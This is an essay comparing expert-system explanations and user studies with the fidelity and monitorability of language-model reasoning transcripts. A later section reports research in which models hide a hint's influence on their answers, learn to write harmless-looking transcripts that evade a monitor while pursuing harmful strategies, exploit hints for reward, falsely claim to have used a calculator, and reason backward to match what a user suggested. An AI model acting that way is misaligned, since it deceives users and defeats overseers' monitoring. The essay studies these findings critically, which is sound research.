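In a sample session, a user asks why the tool has a cutting insert of size 15. RIETO answers that a square insert of that size suits cuts with a medium chip section. The user then asks for the reason behind this recommendation and for its source, which is a basic textbook on lathes.

If no recommendation survives the third step, RIETO tells the user that it cannot justify the value and lists the recommendations for a different value. Kühn and Birk defend RIETO mainly on the basis of this ability to criticise. They accept that developers need a trace to check whether the planning program works correctly, but argue that end users care about how close the plan is to the best possible one. A planning program has to ignore some knowledge to find any plan at all, whereas RIETO examines one setting at a time and can consider everything relevant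 to it. They therefore expect RIETO's judgement to be better than the planner's.

That is plausible for a lathe, but they offer no test of it, and RIETO draws on the same knowledge base as the planner. A wrong recommendation about cast iron could therefore lead to a bad cutting speed and then be used to justify it.

The third step also favours the plan, as Kühn and Birk acknowledge. If one recommendation supports the cutting speed and three oppose it, a user who asks "why?" will read only the one in favour. RIETO also lets the user propose a different speed and ask "why not?", which gives the arguments on both sides, and another command lists everything that applies. But the user has to suspect a problem before asking, and seeing only an argument in favour gives them little reason to suspect one.

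### When an explainer fails to find a reason

When RIETO reports that it cannot justify a setting, that report may be more useful to a user than any of its justifications. For example, an expert system might give 80 right answers in 100, while a separate explainer looks for arguments for each answer.

Suppose the explainer finds a good case for 76 of the 80 right answers but only 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Then 76 of the 84 answers with a good case are right, or about 90%. Of the 16 without one, 12 are wrong, so the user knows which answers to check.

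Now suppose a more resourceful explainer finds a good case for 76 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones. Of the 95 answers with a good case, 76 are right, which is 80%, the same as without any explanations. Its explanations may be better written and more persuasive, but they don't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. In the signal detection terms that Woods borrowed, they can only shift the user's response criterion.

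A reconstructive explainer helps people check an expert system's answers only if it often fails to support the wrong ones. Designers can measure this without users by running the explainer on answers they know to be wrong and counting how many it supports. It should support fewer of them if its knowledge comes from different sources than the expert system's.

Wick suggested that a system could assign more confidence to a hypothesis supported by several problem-solving methods. He also thought that trying to justify rules a system had learned from experience might reveal exceptions that the learning process had missed. Both uses treat the explainer as a check on the system, so it must be able to reach different conclusions.

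### Who needs which kind

The objection is decisive for anyone asking about the program itself. A builder looking for a faulty rule needs the trace, and so does an investigator working out why a patient received the wrong drug. A reconstruction could lead either of them to look in the wrong place.

A student of medicine or building, by contrast, wants to understand infections or damp and will later have to work without the program. It hardly matters to the student whether the program used the explanation's facts in its own reasoning, as long as they are true and support the conclusion. A separate explainer could supply the teaching material that MYCIN's rules lacked.

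The dispute is hardest to settle for the physician or householder who has to decide whether to act on the advice. Kühn and Birk are right that this person mainly wants to know whether the advice is good. An independent case for the advice is relevant evidence, but only if the explainer also reports what counts against the advice and reports when it finds no case. Someone who uses the program repeatedly also has to learn when it tends to go wrong, and they can learn that only from an account of its actual reasoning.

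Careful wording could avoid much of the deception. "Rain is the likely cause, because the mortar has gaps" is a claim about the wall, which the householder can check by looking at it. Rewording it as "The program concluded that rain was the cause because the mortar has gaps" makes it a claim about the program, which may be false in a loosely coupled explanation. A reconstructive explainer can honestly make the first claim, but it should make the second only when the clues it received support it. The same distinction applies when a separate model summarises a language model's reasoning for its users.

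## Physicians and auditors: which explanations users wanted and which changed their minds

Most claims about what users need from an explanation came from people who built expert systems or watched others use them. A few researchers asked users directly or gave them different explanations and measured the effect.

### What physicians asked for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about programs that give medical advice. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing and answered before it began. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians who were not taking the course. The questionnaire was mailed to 149 such physicians, and 41% replied.

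The physicians rated 15 statements about what such a program should do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Explanation came first. These are some of the ratings:

| Rank | The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| 2 | be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| 3 | display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
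| 7 | simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| 9 | take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| 13 | never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| 14 | never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| 15 | become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Physicians did not necessarily care more about explanations than about accuracy. The statements on accuracy required that a program *never* make a mistake, and a physician could reject that as unrealistic and still want a program that was nearly always right. A physician who expected occasional mistakes would also have a good reason to want explanations, which might help to catch them.

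Teach and Shortliffe recommended that programs justify their advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms, and warned that physicians would reject dogmatic advice no matter how accurate it was. But a physician who hopes to catch mistakes needs an explanation that is unpersuasive when the advice is wrong.

The survey does not show which kind of explanation physicians wanted, because its statement about explanation could apply to either a rule trace or a justification. Almost half of the respondents had no experience with computers, so many were presumably imagining the program they were rating. But their demands were fairly stable. Half of the course participants answered again afterwards, and their average rating across the 15 statements rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but the relative importance of the statements did not change. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledged that they could not generalise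 with certainty to physicians across the country, because nearly everyone in the sample had academic connections.

### Three explanations for auditors

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared traces, justifications and strategic explanations. In a laboratory study, twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system that offered all three.

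An invented case shows how these might differ. Suppose the system concludes that a company's unsold goods are worth less than its accounts claim:

- **Trace:** the quantity of unsold goods has grown by 30% and sales have not grown, so the goods are probably overvalued.
- **Justification:** goods that stay unsold tend to go out of date, and the company will have to sell them at a discount.
- **Strategic explanation:** the system examined unsold goods first because mistakes there have a large effect on reported profit.

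Ye and Johnson measured how the explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions. They found that explanations could make the advice more acceptable, and that justification was the type that most changed the auditors' attitudes.

This result supports Clancey and Swartout, who had both noted that traces left out justification. It also reflected poorly on the products then on sale. Southwick had reported in 1991 that many commercial tools for building expert systems offered only minor variations on MYCIN's traces, partly because a general-purpose tool could not include knowledge of a particular subject.

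In their 1999 research review, *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to suggest why justification might persuade. In this model, a claim rests on data, a *warrant* connects the data to the claim, and *backing* gives a reason to accept the warrant. In the damp-wall program, "rain is coming through" is the claim, the height of the patch is the data, and Rule 3 is the warrant. The backing is the fact that ground water seldom rises above a metre. A trace supplies everything except the backing, so it gives a reader who doubts the rule no reason to accept it.

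One experiment with twenty auditors is too small to show how large the advantage of justification is, or whether it extends to other professions. Ye and Johnson expected similar results in fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and cannot readily be verified. But a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer would also do the most harm in those fields, because the user has no quick way to discover the mistake.

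### Persuasion as a measure of success

Changing users' beliefs is a good result only if they come to believe the right things. Suppose users rate their belief in each piece of advice from 0 to 10, starting at 5, and 80% of the advice is right. One type of explanation raises belief to 8 whether the advice is right or wrong. Another raises belief in right advice to 7 and lowers belief in wrong advice to 3. The first raises average belief more, by 3 points compared with 1.2, but only the second helps users tell right advice from wrong.

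The first explanation produces an average increase of 3 points, and the second produces 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points. The second therefore looks less than half as effective, although it is the only one that helps users tell good advice from bad. In Woods's signal detection terms, the first changes only the response criterion. Either pattern could have produced Ye and Johnson's result.

Ratings of the system have a similar weakness. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* reports that adding justifications improved users' opinions of a program on almost everything, including its ease of use, which the justifications had not affected. The users had probably formed a better impression of the whole program, which could easily make them more willing to accept its mistakes too.

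In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) object that research on newer systems still relies heavily on surveys of user satisfaction. They question whether such surveys can distinguish explanations people can act on from "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but have no useful content.

A rule trace can also persuade for reasons unrelated to its content. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, gave 84 people advice with the same arguments but attributed it to different sources. The participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and was written as if-then rules, and people who think a problem is easy have less reason to check the answer.

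### When people look at an explanation

Gregor and Benbasat concluded that explanations matter to users when something about the advice seems anomalous, when they want to learn, and when they lack a particular piece of knowledge they need to help solve the problem. They found that people do not use explanations that take too much effort to get. They recommended fitting explanations to the case at hand and either displaying them automatically, if this could be done without getting in the way, or putting them behind a link.

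Even a little effort can be too much for people to bother with an explanation. In the experiment in which justifications improved ratings of ease of use, having to press a single key may have affected whether people viewed an explanation.

Surprising advice does not always lead users to open more explanations. In a 1993 thesis, *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, Dhaliwal had 80 novices and experts use an expert system for financial analysis. They opened the most explanations when they partly agreed with the system, and the fewest when they agreed or disagreed with it very strongly. Those who disagreed strongly may have dismissed the advice without wanting to know the reasons for it.

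The users who agreed strongly are a greater concern. If a user has made the same mistake as the system, nothing seems wrong, so the user is unlikely to look at the trace or justification that could reveal the error. A better explanation does not solve this unless the program displays it without being asked.

Users may not study an expert system's advice before accepting it. In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) tested 71 people with an expert system that gave wrong advice, and 36 agreed with it every time. The 36 reported less mental effort, remembered less and thought the cases were easier than did those who disagreed at least once. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system.

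This is good evidence that some people accept bad advice without examining it. It doesn't show how many would do so at work, where they would be responsible for the outcome.

### Whether explanations improved decisions

Suermondt and Cooper measured decisions as well as opinions in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (1993). They studied explanations of ALARM, a program that used monitor readings during surgery to calculate the probabilities of various emergencies. ALARM was a Bayesian network, in which each observation changes the probabilities of the things connected to it. A second program, INSITE, showed which findings supported or counted against ALARM's conclusion, and the chain of connections through which each finding affected it.

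Six residents in anaesthesia and seven medical students each assessed ten written cases. They first listed the possible diagnoses and what they would do next, then consulted ALARM and answered again. For half of the cases they could also use INSITE, so explanations were available in 65 assessments and unavailable in the other 65.

| After consulting ALARM, the participant... | Without explanations | With explanations |
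|---|---|---|
| added at least one new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| became more confident, judging by their planned actions | 19 | 31 |
| became less confident, judging by their planned actions | 10 | 4 |
| rated the advice better than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 |
| thought ALARM's model was too simple for the case | 14 | 24 |

People with explanations added fewer wrong diagnoses, but did not find the advice more helpful. They also seem to have been more critical of ALARM, perhaps because INSITE let them see how many possibilities the model left out. This difference could fairly easily be due to chance, though (p = 0.10). All of these statistics assume that the 130 assessments were independent, but they came from only 13 people, so the evidence is weaker than it appears.

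The more serious limitation is that Suermondt and Cooper chose only cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first. They did this to avoid misleading participants, but it meant that anyone who moved closer to the program's answer became more accurate. An explanation that only persuaded people to follow ALARM could have prevented the same wrong diagnoses. Suermondt and Cooper listed as an open question whether, when the program was wrong, explanations would create false confidence or help users reject its advice.

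Dhaliwal's experiment provides better evidence that usefulness ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions. Some explanations were available before the system gave its conclusion, and others afterwards. Users who opened more of the later explanations made more accurate judgements, but those who opened more of the earlier ones did not. Usefulness ratings showed the opposite pattern, rising with use of the earlier explanations but not the later ones.

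Justifications improved accuracy when users opened them after the system gave its conclusion, which suggests that justifications can do more than persuade. But users chose how many to open, so part of the improvement may have occurred because careful users read more of them and also judged better.

Mao, in *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (1995), reduced this problem by making the explanations easier to reach. In the experiment, 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students analysed a company's finances with one of two expert systems. Both systems contained the same information, but one linked directly to explanations of the underlying concepts. People with the links opened more of these explanations and made significantly more accurate decisions. Their comments while working showed that the explanations helped most with unfamiliar concepts.

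An overall accuracy score still doesn't show whether users accepted more good advice, rejected more bad advice, or both.

More recent research on Bayesian networks has tested understanding with questions that have correct answers. In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* (2025), people who had either words or pictures added to the basic display did better on questions about how an observation affected a conclusion, and for some types of question, having both worked best. This is a more demanding test than measuring satisfaction, but people can understand how a model reached its conclusion without knowing whether to accept it.

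### Learning from the explanations

Woods worried that people who relied on expert systems would lose the skill to check them. Odom and Dorr (1995) tested whether explanations could prevent this, using an expert system that helped novices assess the safeguards in a company's payroll system. They compared three amounts of explanation, given either throughout the session or, as was traditional, at the end.

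People gained less factual knowledge when they were given more explanation at the end of the session. When explanations came throughout the session, more detail helped up to a point, possibly where information overload began. None of the versions affected whether people learned the procedure. These results suggest that even a good justification can fail to help if people see it only after finishing the work.

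### The readers who asked for traces

Traces may still be useful to some users, despite the evidence in favour of justifications. In Mao's experiment, "How" explanations, the closest equivalent to a trace, made up a much larger share of experts' requests than of novices'. Experts asked for proportionally fewer justifications and strategic explanations.

This seems to conflict with Ye and Johnson, whose experienced auditors found justifications the most convincing, but people can be convinced by an explanation they wouldn't have asked for. An experienced accountant already knows why unsold goods lose value, so they may want to check which figures the system used and whether it overlooked something. The same accountant might still find a well-stated reason convincing when a researcher presents it.

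Users in Dhaliwal's experiment opened significantly fewer strategic explanations than explanations of the other two kinds. This is disappointing for NEOMYCIN's approach, but these users were doing financial analysis and were mainly trying to judge a set of conclusions. A physician halfway through answering a program's fifty questions has more reason to want its strategy explained.

ALARM's users benefited from something close to a trace, since INSITE described the connections the network actually used. Unlike MYCIN's rules, those connections ran through intermediate steps in how the heart and lungs work, so an accurate account of the program's reasoning also included some of the medical reasons. INSITE also showed the findings that counted against the conclusion, which gave users a specific reason to doubt it.

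An auditor who suspects that the system has misread a company's sales figures has to look for the error, much as a developer does when debugging the program. A general explanation of why unsold goods lose value would not help the auditor find it.

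## Language-model transcripts: how closely they match the computation

A user who kept typing HOW would eventually reach any wrong fact or badly written rule that had affected MYCIN's advice. Someone who searches a language model's reasoning transcript for a mistake may not find it, because the transcript can leave out something that changed the answer and can include steps that had no effect on it.

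### How a model writes a transcript

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a series of layers, each of which does many calculations in parallel. It then adds the token to the text and starts again at the first layer. A reasoning model writes its transcript this way before its answer, so the transcript is part of the text it uses to produce the answer.

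Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why writing out intermediate results helps a model with hard problems. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, which limits how many steps the model can take in sequence. If the model writes down an intermediate result, its early layers can use that result on the next pass. The transcript serves as working memory, like the notes a person makes during a long multiplication.

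A model first learns to predict text written by people, which is probably why its transcripts read like human reasoning. Developers then use reinforcement learning, giving the model problems and rewarding it when its final answer is right. In the purest form of this training, nobody grades the transcript. Training favours transcripts that help the model reach right answers, whether or not they describe more accurately how it reached them.

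Because nobody penalises the transcript, readers may find things in it that developers train models to keep out of their answers, such as a plan to cheat. But the training doesn't reward readable or complete transcripts either, and Korbak and colleagues worry that much more of this training could push transcripts away from ordinary English. Grading the transcripts creates a different problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Baker and colleagues in which the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the transcripts. The models learned to write harmless-looking transcripts while still carrying out harmful strategies.

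Barez and colleagues also cite experiments in which adding meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, enabled models to solve problems they had previously failed. The extra tokens let the models do more computation. A transcript could help in the same way even if its sentences don't describe the calculation.

MYCIN's trace had no influence on its advice, which was the same whether or not a user typed WHY. A language model's transcript comes before the answer and can change it. The transcript may therefore be part of the computation, but the model's design does not guarantee that it is.

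### Hints that change the answer

A common test of fidelity is to plant a hint in a question and check whether the transcript mentions it. Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. The test works like this:

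1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, this time with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If its answer changes to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another language model reads the transcript and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

Young tested models on 498 questions with five kinds of written hint. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, and 69.7% of the transcripts from those runs contained an acknowledgment of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

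| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to the main judge | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search with other judges for unclear cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
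| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the hint that cites a professor. The keyword search accepted any transcript with a phrase such as "professor believes", whereas the main judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. A transcript can mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. Whether such a transcript is accurate depends partly on how accuracy is defined, so a percentage for a model's fidelity means little without a description of the test used.

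Chen and colleagues had reported much lower rates of acknowledgement, 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and a possible update to the model. Some of the unacknowledged hints may also have had no effect, because any change to a question can alter a model's answer, and the new answer will sometimes match the hint by chance. Still, every model Young tested failed to mention the hint in a substantial number of cases.

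Training on final answers can make transcripts match the computation even less closely. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, the hints were mentioned in its transcripts less than 2% of the time.

Answers reveal even less than transcripts. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 models. The hint was acknowledged only in the transcript in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of the cases.

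### Adding 36 and 59

Hint experiments study only a model's inputs and outputs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model whose parts often correspond to recognisable concepts, and used it to trace which parts contributed to an answer. They then suppressed the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether the answer changed as they had predicted from the copy.

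When the model added 36 and 59, it used two pathways at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a memorised fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

Barez and colleagues (2026) include this among their examples of unfaithful transcripts in a revised version of their paper. But the model wrote the explanation after the answer, in reply to a separate question, so it was closer to REX's reconstructed explanations, which connected an answer to textbook knowledge that the program hadn't used.

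Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process of adjustment that rewards correct predictions. Nothing in training makes the model's explanations describe how it actually adds.

They also studied three cases in which the reasoning came before the answer:

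- **The square root of 0.64.** The model's internal activity showed it working out the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied.
- **The cosine of 23,423.** The model could not calculate this directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.
- **The same cosine, with a suggested answer.** The problem required the model to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out a final answer of 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

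In the third case, when the user's suggested number was changed, the model's written steps changed to reach the new number. The model still got 8 for the square root of 64 whatever the user suggested. These tests are better evidence than a transcript's tone or neatness because they show which inputs the steps depended on.

These cases show that both kinds of transcript exist, but not how common each is. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from the successes. Their method also could not show why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

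### Steps that come after the answer

A transcript can also mislead readers about when the model settled on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small program that estimates the model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy questions that mainly required recalling a fact, the probe could identify the answer long before a monitor reading the transcript could. On difficult science questions that required several steps, they found what they call genuine reasoning. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80% on the easier set and 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy.

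*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in several model families. The probability of the final answer often jumped to a high level in a single step, and later steps did not change it.

A transcript that continues to compare options after the answer has settled gives a false strategic explanation, as NEOMYCIN would have if it had reported that it was still testing a hypothesis it had already accepted. The later steps may still be useful as a check, just as rechecking a sum can be useful even when it turns up no mistake. Boppana and colleagues also found that moments of apparent doubt, such as going back to try another approach, occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's estimate shifted sharply, so those passages seem to reflect real uncertainty.

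Probes also have limits. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model whose internal activity favoured one answer while its written derivation produced a different value. The paper also cautions that, for mathematical derivations, its method may detect commitment to a particular answer rather than knowledge of the solution.

Sometimes the written steps are wrong but the answer is right. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a transcript in which a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. MYCIN could not have corrected an error silently like this, because if one of its rules had concluded 16, the next would have used 16, and a reader could have followed the error to the end.

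### Whether a transcript explains anything

Barez and colleagues conclude from such evidence that a transcript alone does not explain a model's answer. Their 2026 version sets out four conditions for a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance:** each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer depends on the written reasoning and is not a conclusion that the reasoning merely defends.
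- **Completeness:** the transcript includes every critical influence on the answer.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as logic or law.

The other three conditions are enough to judge fidelity without soundness. When someone entered the damp-wall program's height rule backwards, its trace accurately showed the unsound reasoning that resulted. Barez and colleagues accept that a model can reason incorrectly and that soundness is "not a strict requirement", yet they also call the four conditions jointly necessary.

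They support their concern with a survey of 1,000 research papers that mention this kind of reasoning, mostly from the year before June 2025. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers relied on transcripts as accounts of what a model was doing, as part of their method or as a reason to consider a system safe. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers from excerpts.

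The 2025 version argues that transcripts diverge from the computation because a model's layers work on many things in parallel, while a transcript has to present one sequence. A model asked for the square root of 144 might simultaneously recall that 12 times 12 is 144, apply a procedure and match the problem to similar ones. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a transcript, the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues take this to mean that the model was not relying on the step. But if another route can take over when one is removed, the experiment shows only that the step was not needed, and it may still have contributed when it was there.

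Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments misclassify incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short text must omit most of a model's parallel computation, and it may omit the hint as well. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the transcripts that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

This is a fair criticism of using hint experiments as the only measure. But whether an omission matters depends on what the reader needs. A student who knows that a professor's opinion changed the model's answer has a reason to discount that answer. A transcript that leaves out this influence and gives textbook arguments instead is seriously misleading, even if each step it shows also influenced the answer.

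Barez and colleagues consider the opposing view that a transcript can be useful even if it doesn't match the computation. For example, a model might reach a diagnosis by matching the case to similar ones in its training data, then justify it from medical textbooks in terms a physician can check. This is much the same argument that Wick and Thompson made for REX, and it has the same weakness, since the physician learns nothing about which patients the model is likely to misdiagnose.

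### Problems that a model cannot solve in its head

The strongest defence of transcripts applies to tasks a model can't do without writing. Korbak and colleagues argue that a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the transcript, because the model has nowhere else to keep its intermediate results. On easier tasks, the model may still tend to write its reasoning down, but a monitor can't rely on it doing so.

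METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in August 2025. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* describes how METR gave three models mathematics problems that the models had failed in ten out of ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A model that then got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from trivial to complicated. One, a note about a software change, gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. The line has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056.

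The researchers first measured whether each model could decipher a clue without writing anything. Of the 21,272 runs with clues that required writing, only three had transcripts that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. The clues they copied from Anthropic's earlier tests, including the professor's opinion, were trivial for every model. This largely reconciles the two sets of results, since a model can adopt a professor's answer in one step but needs several to count characters.

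METR counted a transcript as faithful if it met either condition, a lenient standard, as its own example shows. The clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The transcript claims that a dream instructed the model to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR's relaxed definition counts this as faithful because the transcript includes the full calculation. Under a stricter definition that required the transcript to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complicated clues. The dream is an obvious warning to someone monitoring the model, but it gives users a false account of where the answer came from.

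METR also used another model to detect from the transcripts whether a run had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. These rates are impressive, but the detector's usefulness depends on how common the behaviour is. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, it would correctly flag about 99 runs and wrongly flag about 376, so only about one flag in five would be correct. A developer might be willing to investigate them all, but an ordinary user probably would not.

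The researchers needed an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, because otherwise Claude Sonnet 3.7 typically ignored them. They also excluded clues that a model could not reliably solve. Their results describe models that used a clue when encouraged to. Models that have learned to exploit a clue may behave differently.

Newer models also need their transcripts less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow the model through its transcripts, and said the model can complete many more tasks without one. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its transcripts were still legible and informative.

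METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. A clue that these models had to write out their reasoning to use might be trivial for GPT-6 Astra, so its transcripts may not be as complete. The argument about working memory still holds for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, but there are now fewer of them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which planted errors in transcripts and measured their effect on what followed, also links a transcript's causal role to the difficulty of the task. A reader usually can't tell how difficult a question is for a particular model.

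The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Korbak and colleagues accept that transcripts are incomplete, and Barez and colleagues want people to keep using them for communication and monitoring. METR's results are good evidence that transcripts can reveal complicated misbehaviour. They are much weaker evidence that a user can learn from a transcript why a model gave a particular answer, because the influences that user most needs to know about are often simple.

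### MYCIN's three questions, put to a transcript

Barez and colleagues give a typical transcript for a question about the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The transcript begins with the statement that the perimeter is the sum of all the sides and that the third side is missing. The next steps are to find the third side, 13 cm, with Pythagoras' theorem and to add the three lengths to get 30 cm.

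| The reader asks | What the transcript gives | What MYCIN's trace gave in a comparable position |
|---|---|---|
| Which step is this? | Every calculation, in order | The rule and its conditions |
| Why is the step sound? | The name of the theorem, which applies because the triangle is right-angled | Nothing beyond the rule itself |
| Why take this step now? | The perimeter needs all three sides, and one is missing | The goal that the rule served, but no reason for choosing that rule first |

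By these standards the transcript is the better explanation, because it includes the justification and strategy that MYCIN's traces lacked. A language model easily generates such reasons, but it is hard to find out whether they had anything to do with the answer.

That hardly matters for the triangle, because a reader can check each line. Barez and colleagues describe how it could matter if the question also falsely stated that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32. A model might copy the 32 into its last step with no mention of its source. The theorem and the reason for using it would still be correct, and the mistake would be easy to spot.

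The householder with the damp wall is worse off. They might describe the wall to a language model and mention that a neighbour blames the rain. The transcript gives crumbling mortar and a patch too high for ground water as reasons to conclude that rain is coming through. All three of the householder's questions have good answers, but the neighbour's opinion may have determined the conclusion. The householder could test this by asking again in new conversations without mentioning the neighbour. If the conclusion repeatedly changes, the first transcript omitted something important. If it doesn't, the neighbour's opinion probably made little difference, but the model still may not have relied on the mortar.

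A trained model has no design record like XPLAIN's. Anthropic writes that its Claude models learn their own strategies during training, and that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Developers can keep the training data and the reward rules, but those don't link a particular step to a reason.

Lindsey and colleagues' method is meant to recover part of that missing account from the finished model. Swartout's doubts about working backwards from finished code apply here too, and the task is harder with language models because nobody wrote the code with a reason in mind. If a user asks the model why it treats crumbling mortar as evidence of rain, it can probably give a correct fact about walls, but that reply is new text, not a record of how the model came to make the connection.

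## What readers take from a reasoning transcript

People who use the leading commercial models rarely see the transcripts that researchers test for fidelity. The companies that run these models usually show a summary or a short progress message instead, or hide the text entirely. Models that anyone can download and run are the main exception.

### What the products display

In early 2025 Anthropic gave developers the full reasoning transcripts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, the later Claude 4 models returned a summary instead. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide for developers from that period, gives "preventing misuse" as the reason but doesn't name the misuse. It may be copying, since a rival could train its own model on the transcripts. Developers in the 1980s had a similar worry about rule traces.

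Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's current guide, offers developers three displays:

| Setting | What the developer receives |
|---|---|
| Summarized | A readable summary, written by a different model |
| Omitted (the default on recent models) | The answer, with no readable reasoning |
| Updates | Short progress messages between the model's uses of tools, such as editing a file |

No setting returns the original text, and several recent models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic says the main benefit of the "omitted" setting is that the answer starts to appear sooner. The developer pays for the full reasoning either way and decides how much of the returned text to show users.

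OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the company withholds the original text and provides a summary to developers who request one. It gives no reason for withholding the text. The summaries can also disappear with little notice. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user of OpenAI's coding tool complained that the tool had stopped displaying them in July 2026, although developers who paid for direct access to the model still received them.

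The software developer Armin Ronacher makes a different argument. Models that anyone can download show their reasoning transcripts, which can be long and confusing, and he thinks this is probably a good reason to separate transcripts from what users normally see.

### A summary written by another model

Anthropic's summaries are reconstructive explanations, like REX's, and the model that did the reasoning never receives them. REX's explainer searched a textbook for its own path to the conclusion, whereas a summariser condenses the transcript. The summary therefore follows the transcript fairly closely, but the transcript may already omit things that affected the answer.

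Readers can therefore lose information at two stages, in the transcript and in its summary. Suppose a misleading hint influences 100 answers and the transcripts mention it in 70. If the summariser keeps four out of five of those mentions, readers learn about the hint in only 56 cases.

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the length of a passage is a poor guide to its importance. A transcript about the damp wall might have twenty lines on mortar and one on the neighbour who blames the rain. A sensible editor would cut the line about the neighbour, even if it had determined the answer.

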